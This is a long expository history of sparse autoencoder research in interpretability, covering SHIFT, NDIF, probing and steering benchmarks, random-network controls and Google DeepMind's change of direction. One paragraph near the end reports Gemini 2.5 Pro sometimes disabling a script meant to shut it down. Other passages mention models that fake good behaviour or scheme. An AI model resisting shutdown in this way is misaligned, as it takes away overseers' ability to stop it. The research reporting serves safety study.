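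The team interpreted by hand a circuit of 86 components for sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb must agree with "athlete" and not with the nearer "managers". Some latents detect whether the subject is singular or plural. Others detect the end of the clause in between, which lets the model carry that information forward to the verb. The algorithm is sensible, but the circuit, though small enough for people to read, had a faithfulness of only 0.21, meaning it explained about a fifth of the behaviour.

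The team also automated the search for circuits, using a program that grouped passages on which the model seemed to be doing similar things, then found a circuit for each of thousands of groups. In one group, the text contained "A3" and later another "A", after which the model predicted "4". One latent copied the 3, and another turned a number into the next one. Marks and colleagues left evaluating these automatically found circuits as an open problem.

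### Removing gender from a classifier

The paper's practical test was a procedure called SHIFT, which stands for Spurious Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming. The team tried it on the task that SAEBench later borrowed, a classifier trained only on biographies of male professors and female nurses. It read Pythia-70M's activations. SHIFT works as follows:

1. Find the circuit behind the classifier's answers, which here contained 67 latents.
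2. Read the passages that activate each latent and judge whether it has anything to do with the task. The researchers rejected 55, such as latents that promote words associated with women.
3. Set the rejected latents to zero.
4. If necessary, train the classifier a little more on the same biased data.

The extra training is safe in principle because much of the gender information is no longer available to the classifier, so it has to rely on profession.

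Marks and colleagues tested the results on biographies with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. In the table, the gender column gives the percentage of answers that match the person's gender, with "nurse" counting as female, so 50% is ideal. The last column gives the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
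| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| 55 neurons removed | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with extra training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

SHIFT with extra training did about as well as a classifier trained on balanced data. It also beat a concept bottleneck, a method in which the classifier's only input is how closely a text matches a list of chosen concepts. The researchers could not run SHIFT on neurons because they could interpret almost none of them. The neuron row in the table comes from a version that used the balanced data to choose which neurons to remove. It did worse than SHIFT, which did not have that data.

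The safety argument concerns a harder version of the same problem, in which a model that does what people want behaves the same in training as one that does what looks good to them. Even if researchers can't use any data to tell the two apart, they might still be able to find the unwanted reasoning inside the model and remove it.

### A simpler method does nearly as well

*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a forum post, showed that the test was too easy. Ten of the 55 rejected latents came from the embedding, the representation that a model gives each token before any layer has processed it. Removing only those ten gave an accuracy of 85.6%, and 72.3% for the worst group, compared with 84% and 58.5% when only the other 45 were removed. Most of the benefit therefore came from latents that could do little more than recognise words such as "she".

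The next step was to delete pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the biographies. A classifier trained on the biased data then reached 93.7% accuracy, and 89.2% for the worst group, matching SHIFT without an autoencoder. That classifier read the model's first layer. One trained on the fourth layer, as in the original experiment, reached 86.5%, below SHIFT's 88.5% and well below the 93.1% SHIFT reached with extra training. Deletion matched SHIFT only after the change of layer, but that change takes no extra compute, while training an autoencoder takes a lot. The post criticized the dataset and did not conclude that SHIFT was a bad method.

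In an online discussion, Marks accepted the result, which showed that the task was easier than expected and made Marks less confident that SHIFT would work on more complicated problems. Marks maintained that the conceptual argument still held, because SHIFT was mainly a way to fix a classifier's reliance on gender once someone knows about it, not a way to discover it. SHIFT can do this without labelled examples that separate gender from profession, and Marks argued that hardly any other technique can. Another participant doubted that the situation would arise in practice, since people willing to put so much effort into interpretability could put the same effort into creating the missing data.

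Deleting words is one technique that needs no such examples, at least for gender, which English marks with a short list of words. No similar list exists for "says what the user wants to hear". Marks's argument therefore holds for the cases that matter most to safety, but the biographies provide almost no evidence about them. The forum post suggested tests closer to safety, such as making a reward model (which scores a language model's answers during training) less inclined to favour flattery, and reported no known case of anyone separating concepts of that kind. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, still studied bias, but in a much larger model, Gemma-2-9B. They reduced demographic bias by removing latents, without harming the model's ability to recognise demographic groups.

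### Tools for other researchers

Academics also built tools for the rest of the field, the largest of which came from David Bau's group at Northeastern. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus et al., 2024) begins with a survey of 184 interpretability papers. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% studied only models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam where guessing gets 25%. Far better open models existed, but few university groups could run them. A model with 530 billion parameters needs about a terabyte of GPU memory just to load.

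The group's answer was to separate the experiment from the model. A researcher writes a few lines of Python using the NNsight package, which records them as a list of operations and their connections. NNsight can send this list to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service that keeps large models loaded. Many people share each loaded copy, so they don't have to pay for their own. NDIF carries out the operations while the model runs and sends back only the values the researcher asked for. In one example, setting three neurons in an eight-billion-parameter model to a high value as it processes "The truth is the" makes it continue with "lie" instead of "truth". Moving between a laptop and NDIF requires changing only one setting in the code.

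The US National Science Foundation announced a $9 million grant for the project. HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models* records that the award runs from May 2024 to April 2028 and that the agency had committed $6.2 million by August 2025. The money comes from public funding for science in general rather than from the charities that paid for much of the newer community's work. The grant also covers training and a network of 63 universities and colleges. Wiegreffe is on the project's advisory board, according to NDIF.

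The service runs on 32 GPUs at a supercomputing centre in Illinois. NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box* reports that it offers free access to models of up to 671 billion parameters, that more than 110 published papers have used NDIF or NNsight, and that the project's Discord server has more than 1,200 members. A separate NDIF list has 32 papers. Neither paper count is dated, and the larger one may include work by researchers who ran NNsight on their own machines.

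Other groups have built on the system. *nnterp* (2025) gives models of different designs a common interface, so the same experiment runs on all of them. Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues set up a European copy, *eDIF* (2025), in Germany with eight GPUs as part of a master's programme. They had 29 applicants for a six-week trial and accepted 16, from seven countries. Use rose to more than 700 requests in a day near the end, with occasional freezes. Participants rated it 4.2 out of 5 for ease of use, and many preferred NNsight to TransformerLens because it could run experiments remotely.

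These tools work only on models whose weights are public. In a 2024 memo, *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight*, Bau objected that independent researchers cannot examine the internals of closed commercial models.

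## Entrants test sparse autoencoders against simple methods

Deleting a few words did about as well as SHIFT on the biographies of professors and nurses. By early 2025, researchers had compared sparse autoencoders with simple methods on very few other tasks. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) listed eight published autoencoder designs but only a handful of such comparisons.

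Some of these tests favoured autoencoders. Besides SHIFT, one study used latents to find unwanted features in a model that scores answers, and another removed latents to stop a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for searching text. Each looked at a single example, and the baselines varied in strength. But in September 2024 Chaudhary and Geiger found latents worse than neurons at separating facts about places, and in October Farrell, Lau and Conmy found that holding latents at fixed values removed knowledge about bioweapons less effectively than baselines did.

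### Probes on 113 datasets

Kantamneni and Engels, both at MIT, did their study as part of MATS, with Nanda as senior author. It came out in February 2025, 16 months after Anthropic's paper on the one-layer model. Engels already knew sparse autoencoders from work on Switch autoencoders.

They chose probing because it has practical uses and because autoencoders could plausibly help with it. An ordinary probe must find a useful direction in a space with thousands of dimensions, and with few labelled examples it can settle on one that fits them by chance. If an autoencoder has already separated the model's concepts, a probe only has to pick the right latents.

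Each of the 113 datasets covers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page, whether one sentence follows from another, or whether an athlete plays basketball. The researchers ran Gemma-2-9B on each text and recorded the activation at the last token in one layer. For the autoencoder probes, they found the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples, and trained a linear probe on those. As baselines, they trained five standard classifiers directly on the activations, from a linear probe to a small neural network. They scored every probe by its AUC, the chance that it rates a random "yes" example above a random "no" example, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe.

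The comparison imitates what a practitioner would do. For each dataset, the researchers tried all the baselines, kept the one that did best on validation data, and scored it on fresh test data. They then repeated this with the autoencoder probes added to the choices. Choosing on validation data prevents them from trying dozens of autoencoders and reporting the one that scored best on the test data by chance. Adding a method can lower the final score if it does best on the validation data but worse on the test data than the method it replaced.

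With up to 1,024 training examples, an autoencoder probe was selected on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. Large, clean datasets leave little room for improvement, so Kantamneni and Engels then made the problem harder. They cut the training examples to as few as two, made one answer much rarer than the other, and flipped up to half of the labels. Autoencoder probes gave no meaningful average gain in any of these conditions.

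They also trained probes on one kind of text and tested them on another, such as translated text. In these tests, the autoencoder probes often did worse than an ordinary linear probe. One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 on French text because it did not respond to the French phrase.

These results conflicted with a test that Anthropic had published in October 2024, in which classifiers built on latents slightly beat ones built on raw activations. Anthropic had used a single dataset, and its classifiers took the highest value that each latent, or each entry in the raw activations, reached anywhere in the text. Kantamneni and colleagues thought the raw-activation baseline was too weak, because a single entry in an activation may not mean anything by itself.

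They checked this on 60 of their datasets. Latents from the last token alone had beaten the baselines on only 2.2% of datasets. Taking the highest value over all tokens raised the figure to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% once the baseline could also use all the tokens, by learning which ones to weight most heavily.

Among the eight autoencoder designs in the study, newer ones gave slightly better probes, but the trend was not statistically significant. More than a year of work on encoders had therefore brought no clear gain on this task. Kantamneni and colleagues did not reject the method altogether. They pointed out that even a perfect list of a model's features might help a probe only a little, in which case a poor result on this task would be weak evidence about whether the latents are the right ones.

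### Detecting and steering 500 concepts

A probe only reads information from a model, but many people wanted to use autoencoders to change what a model does. In January 2025, 15 months after Anthropic's paper, Wu, Arora and colleagues published *AxBench*, which tested both uses. Most of the group were at Stanford, including the language researchers Dan Jurafsky and Christopher Manning.

They studied two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models trained to follow instructions. For each layer they took 500 concepts from the labels that Neuronpedia gives to Gemma Scope's latents, so every concept had a latent that supposedly matched it. Another language model wrote 144 short training examples per concept, half of which contained the concept. The detection test was harder than the training data because it included texts that used a related word in a different sense.

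To test steering, the researchers gave the model ordinary instructions and tried to make it work the concept into its answers. A language model then marked each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (c), following the instruction (i) and being fluent (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

Marks of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5, and a zero on any mark makes the overall score zero, so a method can't do well by making the model repeat "Golden Gate Bridge" endlessly. The researchers chose the best steering strength for each concept on half of the instructions and scored that strength on the other half.

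The table gives averages over the four layers. Detection is measured by AUC and steering by the score above.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (retraining through a small set of added weights) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (the team's own method) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Latent with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
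| Latent chosen using the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Difference in means, the method from the refusal example, is one of the simplest steering methods, and it beat the latents on both tests. Prompting the model to include the concept worked far better than either method.

Poor labels explain much of the detection result. Wu and colleagues accepted that the labels were partly to blame, since automated labelling tends to describe single tokens and miss more abstract concepts. When they used the training examples to find the best latent, instead of relying on the label, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. But a classifier that counted words did almost as well, at 0.914.

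Choosing a better latent did not improve steering. Linear probes showed the same gap, with excellent detection and very poor steering. A direction that detects a concept evidently does not always make the model express it.

### Choosing latents by what they do

The academics Arad, Mueller and Belinkov built their reply, *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (May 2025), on this difference. They argued that researchers had been choosing latents by the text that activates them when they should look at the text the latents produce. One latent in an early layer of Gemma 2 responded reliably to the word "primary". Increasing it a little had no visible effect, and increasing it a lot made the model write "school" repeatedly, as if finishing the phrase "primary school". A latent in a later layer, linked to the word "hair", made the model write a coherent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

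To find latents of the second sort, they calculated which words each latent's direction favours in the model's output. They then strongly increased the latent while the model processed a neutral phrase, "In my experience,", and measured how likely those words became. The test takes one run of the model per latent and no labelled data. Latents with a strong effect on the output were mostly in the last third of the network.

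On AxBench's concepts for the larger model, steering with only the latents that did well on this measure scored 0.546 in one layer and 0.470 in the other. AxBench had reported 0.191 and 0.140 for sparse autoencoders in those layers, 0.602 and 0.580 for LoRA, and about 1.07 in both for prompting.

Better selection accounts for only part of this improvement. When Arad and colleagues reran AxBench's procedure without selection, they got 0.293 and 0.387. In the later layer, the rerun alone produced about three-quarters of the gain. They suggested that their sample of instructions may have differed from AxBench's, or that the language model that scored the outputs was inconsistent. Rejecting a latent also removes its concept from the average, so the improved scores cover fewer concepts than the scores for LoRA and prompting.

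In *Steering LLMs?*, a May 2026 paper from the Technical University of Denmark, Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the labels instead. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with subjects such as "baseball", and looked for latents that were active on posts with a given tag. They kept up to 50 of the best matches per forum and set the steering strength separately for each. On several forums the latents steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though less well than prompting. The tags were simpler than Neuronpedia's labels, and prompting also improved with them.

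Jørgensen and Hansen added the measure of output effects from Arad and colleagues, but it helped only modestly, so the two replies disagree about what had gone wrong. Their own method also needs labelled data, so it loses one of the main attractions of autoencoders. Some latents steer well with this method, but users may not find one for the particular concept they need. Jørgensen and Hansen described steering with latents as "controlled damage" to the model and doubted that it would be much use in a product.

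Researchers were still working on how to select latents in August 2026. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing the latents with the highest statistical scores is not the best strategy on any of several steering tasks. Latents whose directions resemble a linear probe's direction often steer about as well as the top-scoring ones. This may be because the autoencoder split one feature among several latents, so steering with only one of them would leave out part of the feature.

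### Known and unknown concepts

In April 2025, a month before their reply to AxBench, Mueller and Belinkov had released the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark with a larger group of mostly academic researchers. One part compares methods for finding circuits, and the other compares methods for finding where a model stores an intermediate value, such as the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. Researchers test a proposed location by activation patching, checking whether the output changes as it should if only that value had changed. Sparse autoencoder latents did no better than ordinary neurons at locating these values, and a method that learns the right directions from examples did best.

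In all these tests, the researchers had named the concept beforehand. Kenny Peng, Rajiv Movva and colleagues argued in June 2025 that this was the wrong use for autoencoders. Someone who can name a concept can usually collect examples of it, and then a probe or a prompt is enough. In their view, the advantage of autoencoders is that they can find concepts nobody had thought to look for. Wu and colleagues had already acknowledged that the best methods in AxBench work only for concepts known in advance.

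The probing study used one dataset of sentences that linguists had marked as grammatical or ungrammatical. The activations of a latent that responds to ungrammatical text did not match some of these labels, and in those cases the label was often wrong. When the researchers had three language models classify 1,000 of the sentences, the majority answer differed from the label for 25% of them. Another dataset contains texts by people and by ChatGPT. A latent that responds mostly to punctuation separated the two well, which led the researchers to notice that the AI texts were more likely to end with a full stop and the human texts with a space. A probe trained on this dataset could therefore appear to recognise AI writing by checking only the last character.

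Kantamneni and colleagues later found that an ordinary linear probe could reveal both flaws, and they counted this against autoencoders. But they had first found the flaws with latents, and it is much easier to find a known problem again than to notice it the first time. The latent was also considerably more accurate than the linear probe on the mislabelled sentences. However, the researchers used labels in both datasets to pick the latents, so neither case shows an autoencoder finding a concept from unlabelled text.

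### Networks that have learned nothing

Researchers usually defend a dictionary by showing that its latents are easy to explain. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues at the University of Bristol (2025) tested whether such explanations reflect what a network has learned. They published the first version of the paper in January 2025, the same month AxBench appeared.

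They trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. As a control, they fed a trained model meaningless input, giving each token a new random list of numbers every time it appeared. They sampled 100 latents from each autoencoder and scored them by automated explanation, as Cunningham and colleagues had. But here the language model only had to judge whether highlighted words in other passages activated the latent.

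In smaller models, trained networks scored higher than random ones, but the gap narrowed as the models grew, and in the largest model the scores overlapped. The control scored close to chance.

A random network still starts from the same list of numbers each time it processes a given word, and most words are rare. An autoencoder can therefore learn a latent for "Tuesday" from an untrained network, and "the word Tuesday" will be an accurate explanation of it. Heap and colleagues found that in trained networks, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while in random networks they still responded to only one word or a few.

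Bricken and colleagues had already used a random control in 2023, and explanation scores separated their trained one-layer model from the random one. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues also found a clear difference in chess models in 2024. Heap and colleagues showed that this result does not carry over to large language models, which are the ones that matter for safety.

Their first title was "Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers", which many readers took as a criticism of autoencoders. The later title attributes the problem to the metrics, and the paper states that autoencoders may still find more in trained networks. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, Garriga-Alonso, who co-wrote the paper on feature hedging, similarly thinks the result more likely shows that automated explanations are still poor, and expects them to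 improve as language models learn to write more specific descriptions. That would help with abstract latents, but a latent for "Tuesday" would still get a high score, so researchers would also need to measure how abstract each latent is.

Other measures can distinguish trained networks from randomised ones. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), in a version revised after the Bristol results, compares whole dictionaries. Dictionaries from the trained Pythia-70M resembled each other much more than they resembled one from a randomised copy. But Pythia-70M is the smallest model in its family, and the explanation scores already showed a difference at that size.

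### Known features and random dictionaries

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) returned to the kind of experiment Conjecture ran in 2022, using artificial data whose true features are known. The group, based at HSE University in Moscow and several other institutes, had earlier proposed its own autoencoder design.

Conjecture's autoencoders had succeeded on data with only twice as many features as dimensions. Korznikov and colleagues used 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, a ratio of 32, which is closer to what researchers assume about real models. About 20 features were active in each data point. They favored the autoencoders by matching their settings to the data, with exactly 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time.

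In the first version of the data, all features were equally common. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders captured about 67% of the variation in the data but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 true feature directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any latent. The older TopK design recovered 99.9% of the features. In the second version, some features appeared in one data point in 16 and others in one in 300,000, which is more like real language. All four designs captured about 71% of the variation. TopK recovered 43% of the features. The other three recovered only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

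An autoencoder can reconstruct data well without finding the true features, partly because rare features hardly affect the average error. With the frequencies that Korznikov and colleagues chose, the most common 9% of features account for nearly 60% of all appearances, so an autoencoder that learned only those would reconstruct more than half of the data.

The other reason applies even when all features are equally common. When a dictionary has far more directions than the space has dimensions, many combinations of wrong directions can closely reconstruct the input. Suppose the true feature is (1, 0), and the dictionary contains (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) instead. Setting both latents to 5/6 gives exactly (1, 0), although each direction has a cosine of only 0.6 with the true one. Even a single misaligned latent can remove much of the squared error. If its cosine with the true direction is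 0.8, it can remove 0.8², or 64%.

As Conjecture had noted, training can produce a wrong dictionary if its loss is as low as the true dictionary's. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK succeeded because it uses exactly 20 latents for every input, which rules out more wrong solutions.

The group's results on SynthSAEBench suggest that capturing more than 71% of the variation wouldn't necessarily have led to better features. A BatchTopK autoencoder captured 89% of the variation on that benchmark, yet the average cosine between a true feature and its closest latent was only 0.49.

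For real models, Korznikov and colleagues used autoencoders with deliberately restricted training as baselines. In one, the dictionary's directions stayed fixed at random values while the encoder was trained. In another, the encoder's weights stayed fixed at random values while the dictionary was trained. In a third, which they called soft-frozen, the dictionary's directions could change, but their cosine similarity to their random starting values had to stay at 0.8 or more. The table shows results for BatchTopK on one layer of Gemma-2-2B. Probing accuracy uses the single best latent for each concept, and guessing gives 0.5. The editing score comes from the SAEBench task of changing one fact without changing others.

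| Autoencoder | Variation captured | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen directions | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Random directions | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues overstated their result when they concluded that the baselines "match" fully trained autoencoders. For their headline figures, they compared the trained autoencoder with whichever baseline did best on each measure, and no single baseline did well on all of them. Across three layers in two models, the trained autoencoders were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

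The soft-frozen baseline is also less random than it sounds. Each latent's direction must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, but it can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to the start. In a space with thousands of dimensions, nearly every feature is almost at right angles to the start, so the latent can learn a good deal. When the researchers tightened the limit to 0.95, which allows a cosine of only about 0.3, the editing score fell to 0.681.

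Even so, the gaps are small enough to be a problem for anyone who relies on these measures. Entirely random directions scored 0.692 on probing, only 0.03 below the trained autoencoder. With 73,728 latents in the dictionary, some will track almost any concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues presented their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders and recommended training the three baselines alongside any new design.

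### How long the comparisons took

The 2023 papers on sparse autoencoders included baselines, such as neurons, but mainly compared how easy the autoencoder features and the baselines were to explain. Tests on single downstream tasks followed within six to twelve months, and tests across many tasks took longer.

| Test | Published | Time after October 2023 | Where the main researchers worked |
|---|---|---|---|
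| Anthropic's classifiers | October 2024 | 12 months | Original laboratory |
| Wu and colleagues | January 2025 | 15 months | Stanford |
| Heap and colleagues | January 2025 | 15 months | Bristol |
| Kantamneni and colleagues | February 2025 | 16 months | MIT, through MATS |
| Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark | April 2025 | 18 months | Several universities |
| Korznikov and colleagues | 2026 | Over two years | HSE and other institutes |

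Part of the delay came from waiting for Gemma Scope, which AxBench and the probing study both relied on. Both followed about half a year after its release. But the other tests did not need such a large set of autoencoders. The Pythia models were already available in 2023, and Korznikov and colleagues trained each of their autoencoders in about 12 hours on one graphics processor. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that the delay also arose because researchers worked on measures that were easy to improve, such as reconstruction error.

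Universities ran most of the broad tests, but not all the researchers were newcomers. Atticus Geiger, a co-author of AxBench, had published on the causal analysis of neural networks by 2021, and Belinkov had studied translation models in 2017. Some of the criticism also came from the original laboratories. Google DeepMind published its own test on harmful requests in March 2025, and Senthooran Rajamanoharan, who had led its work on the gated and JumpReLU designs, co-wrote the probing study that found no consistent use for sparse autoencoders.

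## Google DeepMind's team changes direction

Rajamanoharan's move from designing autoencoders to testing them was part of a wider change in Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team. In 2024 the team was one of the biggest backers of autoencoders, producing the gated and JumpReLU designs and Gemma Scope. In a progress update that April, Google DeepMind said the team's two main goals were to scale autoencoders to larger models and to do basic science on them. In March 2025 the team gave this work lower priority, and in December it announced that it had stopped aiming for complete reverse engineering.

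### The test on harmful requests

The team had no list of a language model's true features to compare its autoencoders' latents with, so it looked for a practical test. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who reported the results in March 2025, reasoned that if autoencoders were ever going to help with hard problems, such as detecting a model that fakes good behaviour, they should already make something new possible. Even coming close to a good baseline would have encouraged the researchers.

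The team chose to detect harmful requests, and to test the detectors on kinds of request missing from the training data. They expected autoencoders to have an advantage because a probe limited to a few latents would have to rely on concepts such as danger or violence, which should still work on new data, rather than on accidental differences between the training examples.

The team used the nine-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 trained for conversation. The harmful training requests came from HarmBench, a public collection, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. To make the task harder, the team disguised some harmful requests and made others harmless while keeping their alarming words, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. The unfamiliar test set used other collections and other alterations. The training set had 4,046 examples, the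 validation set 1,014 and the unfamiliar test set 3,850.

The linear probe was almost perfect, with an AUC of 1.0 on familiar requests and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. The best single latent could not properly separate even the training examples. Probes using about 20 latents did well on familiar requests but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

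The team also trained linear probes on the autoencoders' reconstructions of the activations. These probes could use the whole reconstruction, so any loss of accuracy came from information the autoencoders had discarded.

| What the linear probe read | Familiar requests | Unfamiliar requests |
|---|---|---|
| Original activations | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| Gemma Scope's reconstruction | 0.0018 lower | 0.048 lower |
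| Reconstruction after further training on conversations | 0.0024 lower | 0.039 lower |

The loss was negligible on familiar requests but more than 15 times larger on unfamiliar ones, so testing only on familiar data would have missed it.

The experiment has two limitations. The baseline already scored 0.999, so the task could not have shown autoencoders to be more accurate. The comparison also slightly favoured the linear probe, because the team had first used autoencoder latents to clean the data, which helped the probe too. For example, one of the latents that best separated the two training collections responded to question marks, which led the team to notice that only the harmless collection contained questions. Smith and colleagues thought they could have found such clues without autoencoders, given more time.

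The team could not tell why the latents did worse. Gemma may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the autoencoder could be working properly while the linear probe combines many small signals. Or Gemma may have the concept and the autoencoder may have failed to learn it.

### The other reasons for the decision

Smith and colleagues called the result "disheartening", but it alone would not have made them change direction. Other groups had found similar weaknesses when using autoencoders for probing, steering and removing knowledge, and most of the successes involved simple concepts or contrived tasks. Latents also had known faults, such as absorption. The team argued that if autoencoders were a big step forward, good uses for them should not be so hard to find.

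The team's own measurements gave little guidance either. Researchers usually average explanation scores over all the latents in a dictionary, which the team showed can be misleading. Suppose a dictionary has 99,000 latents that each detect one rare pair of words, and 1,000 unreadable latents that are always active. Its average score would be excellent because 99% of its latents are easy to explain. But if each word pair appears once in 100,000 tokens, a typical token activates about one readable latent and 1,000 unreadable ones.

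Real dictionaries had a milder form of this problem. JumpReLU's penalty depends on the average number of active latents, which is the same whether two latents are each active on 10% of tokens or one is active on 19% and the other on 1%. The team added a term based on the squares of these frequencies. The squares add up to 0.02 in the even case and 0.0362 in the uneven one, so the new penalty discourages latents that are active very often. It largely eliminated them but made reconstruction slightly less accurate. Explanation scores weighted by frequency tended to improve, though the team was unsure whether the new design was better overall.

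Smith and colleagues then speculated that the field had invested too much in autoencoders. They argued that the large investment made most sense if the method could transform the rest of interpretability, which now looked unlikely. They still expected it to remain helpful for investigating puzzling behaviour, and wanted future research to study its faults instead of improving reconstruction scores.

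The charge of over-investment is hard to check because nobody has counted how many people worked on autoencoders or can say what they would have produced otherwise. It also relies partly on hindsight, since by late 2023 the method had produced strikingly readable latents, and researchers needed experiments to learn how useful they were. The stronger criticism is that the team released hundreds of autoencoders before comparing them with a linear probe on a task like this one, though the comparison needed only a few autoencoders.

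### What the team learned in 2024

In December 2025, the team criticized its own earlier work in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, writing that in the six months after Anthropic's October 2023 paper, it had learned little about whether autoencoders could make any activation readable. In a talk that month, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) dated the unproductive period to the first half of 2024. Either way, the team learned little about this question in about six months of work on the method, despite having several experienced researchers and a large company's computers.

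Researchers scaled autoencoders up and lowered their reconstruction error, but could not say how low the error had to be for autoencoders to be useful, or what a given improvement would make possible. Nanda told an audience that progress came from asking what people could do with the technique. Autoencoders turned out to be good at suggesting unexpected explanations, while simpler methods were better at detecting or changing a concept that a researcher could already name.

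In its December statement, the team drew a general approach from this experience. Researchers should choose a goal that would help make advanced AI safe, then find a *proxy task*, something measurable on today's models that tracks progress towards that goal. They should try the simplest methods first, including ones that don't look inside the model. They can still explore out of curiosity, but the team suggests checking after about two weeks whether the work has led to anything testable.

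In one of its examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read the model's chain of thought and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. They reached this explanation without using any interpretability tools. In a companion post, Google DeepMind made it one of its main aims to investigate why a model took a harmful action.

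The team gave technical reasons for abandoning complete reverse engineering. Autoencoders still left large reconstruction errors. When a researcher removes one component of a model, others may compensate, which hides what the first one did. Newer models also act over many steps and use outside tools, so an explanation of how a model chooses one token covers only a small part of its behaviour. Meanwhile, simple methods had proved useful, as when Anthropic used steering in an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

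### Whether the probes tested the right claim

In an online exchange about the March results, Nanda described three hopes for autoencoders: finding unexpected concepts, representing concepts cleanly, and splitting a model's activations completely into such concepts. He thought the harmful-intent experiment had tested the last two. Marks disagreed, arguing that even a perfect set of latents might not produce better probes.

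If a request's harmfulness depends on 200 concepts, each with a small effect, a probe limited to 20 of them will miss most of the evidence, even if a perfect dictionary has a latent for every concept. An ordinary probe can use all the evidence. In Marks's view, the experiment tested the hypothesis that classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts. That hypothesis could be false however good the autoencoder is.

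Nanda replied that detecting harmful intent matters in its own right, so doing worse than a linear probe still counts against the method. He would have accepted a slightly lower score, but took the size of the gap as a sign that the latents were not the right concepts. He also stressed that he had changed his mind because of many results, including the method's known faults.

Marks's objection applies to the probes that used a few latents, but not to the probes on reconstructions, which had no such limit and still lost accuracy on unfamiliar requests. Those results show that the autoencoders missed some of the information in the activations, but they don't show whether the latents the autoencoders learned were correct.

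Marks also thought the team had drawn too narrow a conclusion, because if a method from outside interpretability does a job better, there is less need for interpretability in general. Marks counted linear probes among these outside methods when people use them only to classify. Marks and the team also valued different uses of interpretability. Marks put only about 35% of its expected value in discovering unanticipated problems, and most of the value in overseeing a model's reasoning when no data can isolate the part that matters. Marks thought a fairer test would let a person read the latents and reject the irrelevant ones, as in SHIFT.

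### The case for complete understanding

Leo Gao, who had led OpenAI's work on TopK autoencoders, answered the December statement within days. In his personal essay *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), he defended the aim of fully understanding how networks work.

Gao's first argument was the field's original one, that researchers can examine a model's mechanism to tell whether it is scheming when they cannot tell from its behaviour. The second was that future AI will probably differ greatly from today's, and researchers who know why a safety method works can better predict when it will fail. Gao also thought that researchers could measure progress towards full understanding. For instance, they can replace a model's activations with values predicted from their explanations and check whether the model still performs as well. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest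 tests, which Gao took as a reason to start with weaker tests and tighten them over time.

The main evidence was *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), by Gao's group at OpenAI. The group trained new models on Python code with most of their weights set to zero, so that each part had few connections. It then gave them simple tasks with two possible continuations and removed as much of each model as it could without spoiling its answers. Gao compared the resulting circuits with a well-known 2022 circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, which had over 1,500 channels in total. The new circuits used about half a dozen channels and neurons for behaviour of similar complexity.

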